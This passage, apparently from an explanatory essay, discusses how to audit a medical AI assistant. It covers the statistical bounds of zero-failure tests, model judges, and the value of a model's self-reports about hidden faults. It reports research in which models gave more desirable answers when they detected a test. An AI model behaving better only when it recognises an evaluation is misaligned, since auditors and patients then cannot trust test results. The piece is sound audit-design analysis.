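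Even if the system never changed a correct answer in the test, the auditor couldn't confirm that it never would. Zero failures in 1,500 independent conversations would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.2%. At that rate, if staff wrongly disputed 10,000 correct answers a year, the system could change 20 of them. The test uses each question five times, so the conversations aren't fully independent, and the upper limit could be as high as 1%.

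The assistant might also behave better if it recognises a test. Okada and colleagues cite research in which models gave more desirable answers when they detected that they were taking a personality test. During a trial period, the auditor could therefore search logs of real conversations for answers that changed after an objection, and have a doctor check a random selection.

Multiple-choice answers are easy to score. For open-ended answers, the auditor may need another model as a judge, and people should check some of that model's decisions. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) warns that agreement between a model's self-report and a model judge isn't evidence that either matches human judgement.

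### The case for giving self-reports more weight

The best argument for relying more on self-reports is that auditors can't test everything. Long tasks involving several people and many tools are expensive to simulate, and some failures are too rare or dangerous to provoke. In such cases, a self-report may be the only evidence specific to the model being audited. It could also reveal a behaviour nobody had thought to look for. Kocielnik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which models trained to make risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking.

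Even an unreliable admission can be useful. Suppose that 1% of models have a hidden fault, that 30% of models with the fault admit to it when asked, and that 2% of models without it say they have it. An admission raises the probability of the fault from 1% to 13%, which is a good reason to investigate. A denial lowers it only to 0.7%.

Training may also improve self-reports. Zeng and colleagues rewarded three open models for predicting their own behaviour correctly, and all three improved overall. The best-trained versions also explained their grading well enough that Claude Opus 4.6 could improve the instructions more from the explanations than from the results. A trained Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than a trained Llama model could, so the improvement didn't depend on the models having special access to their own workings. An auditor who only wants accurate predictions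 doesn't need the model to have such access, but could then ask a different model instead.

Training a model to describe itself can also change the behaviour it describes. The trained versions of GPT-OSS-20B behaved worse on average than the original, even in audits that used no self-reports. An auditor would have to test a trained version separately before relying on its self-reports.

An auditor could record a model's predictions about its own behaviour before a series of tests. If they were consistently more accurate than predictions based on other models' behaviour, the auditor could reasonably give some weight to the model's answers about similar situations that are too expensive to test. Blandfort and Pawar found no such advantage on average. Until a model demonstrates one, its report of a serious fault can justify keeping it away from patients while someone investigates, but its report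 of no fault can't justify skipping the test.
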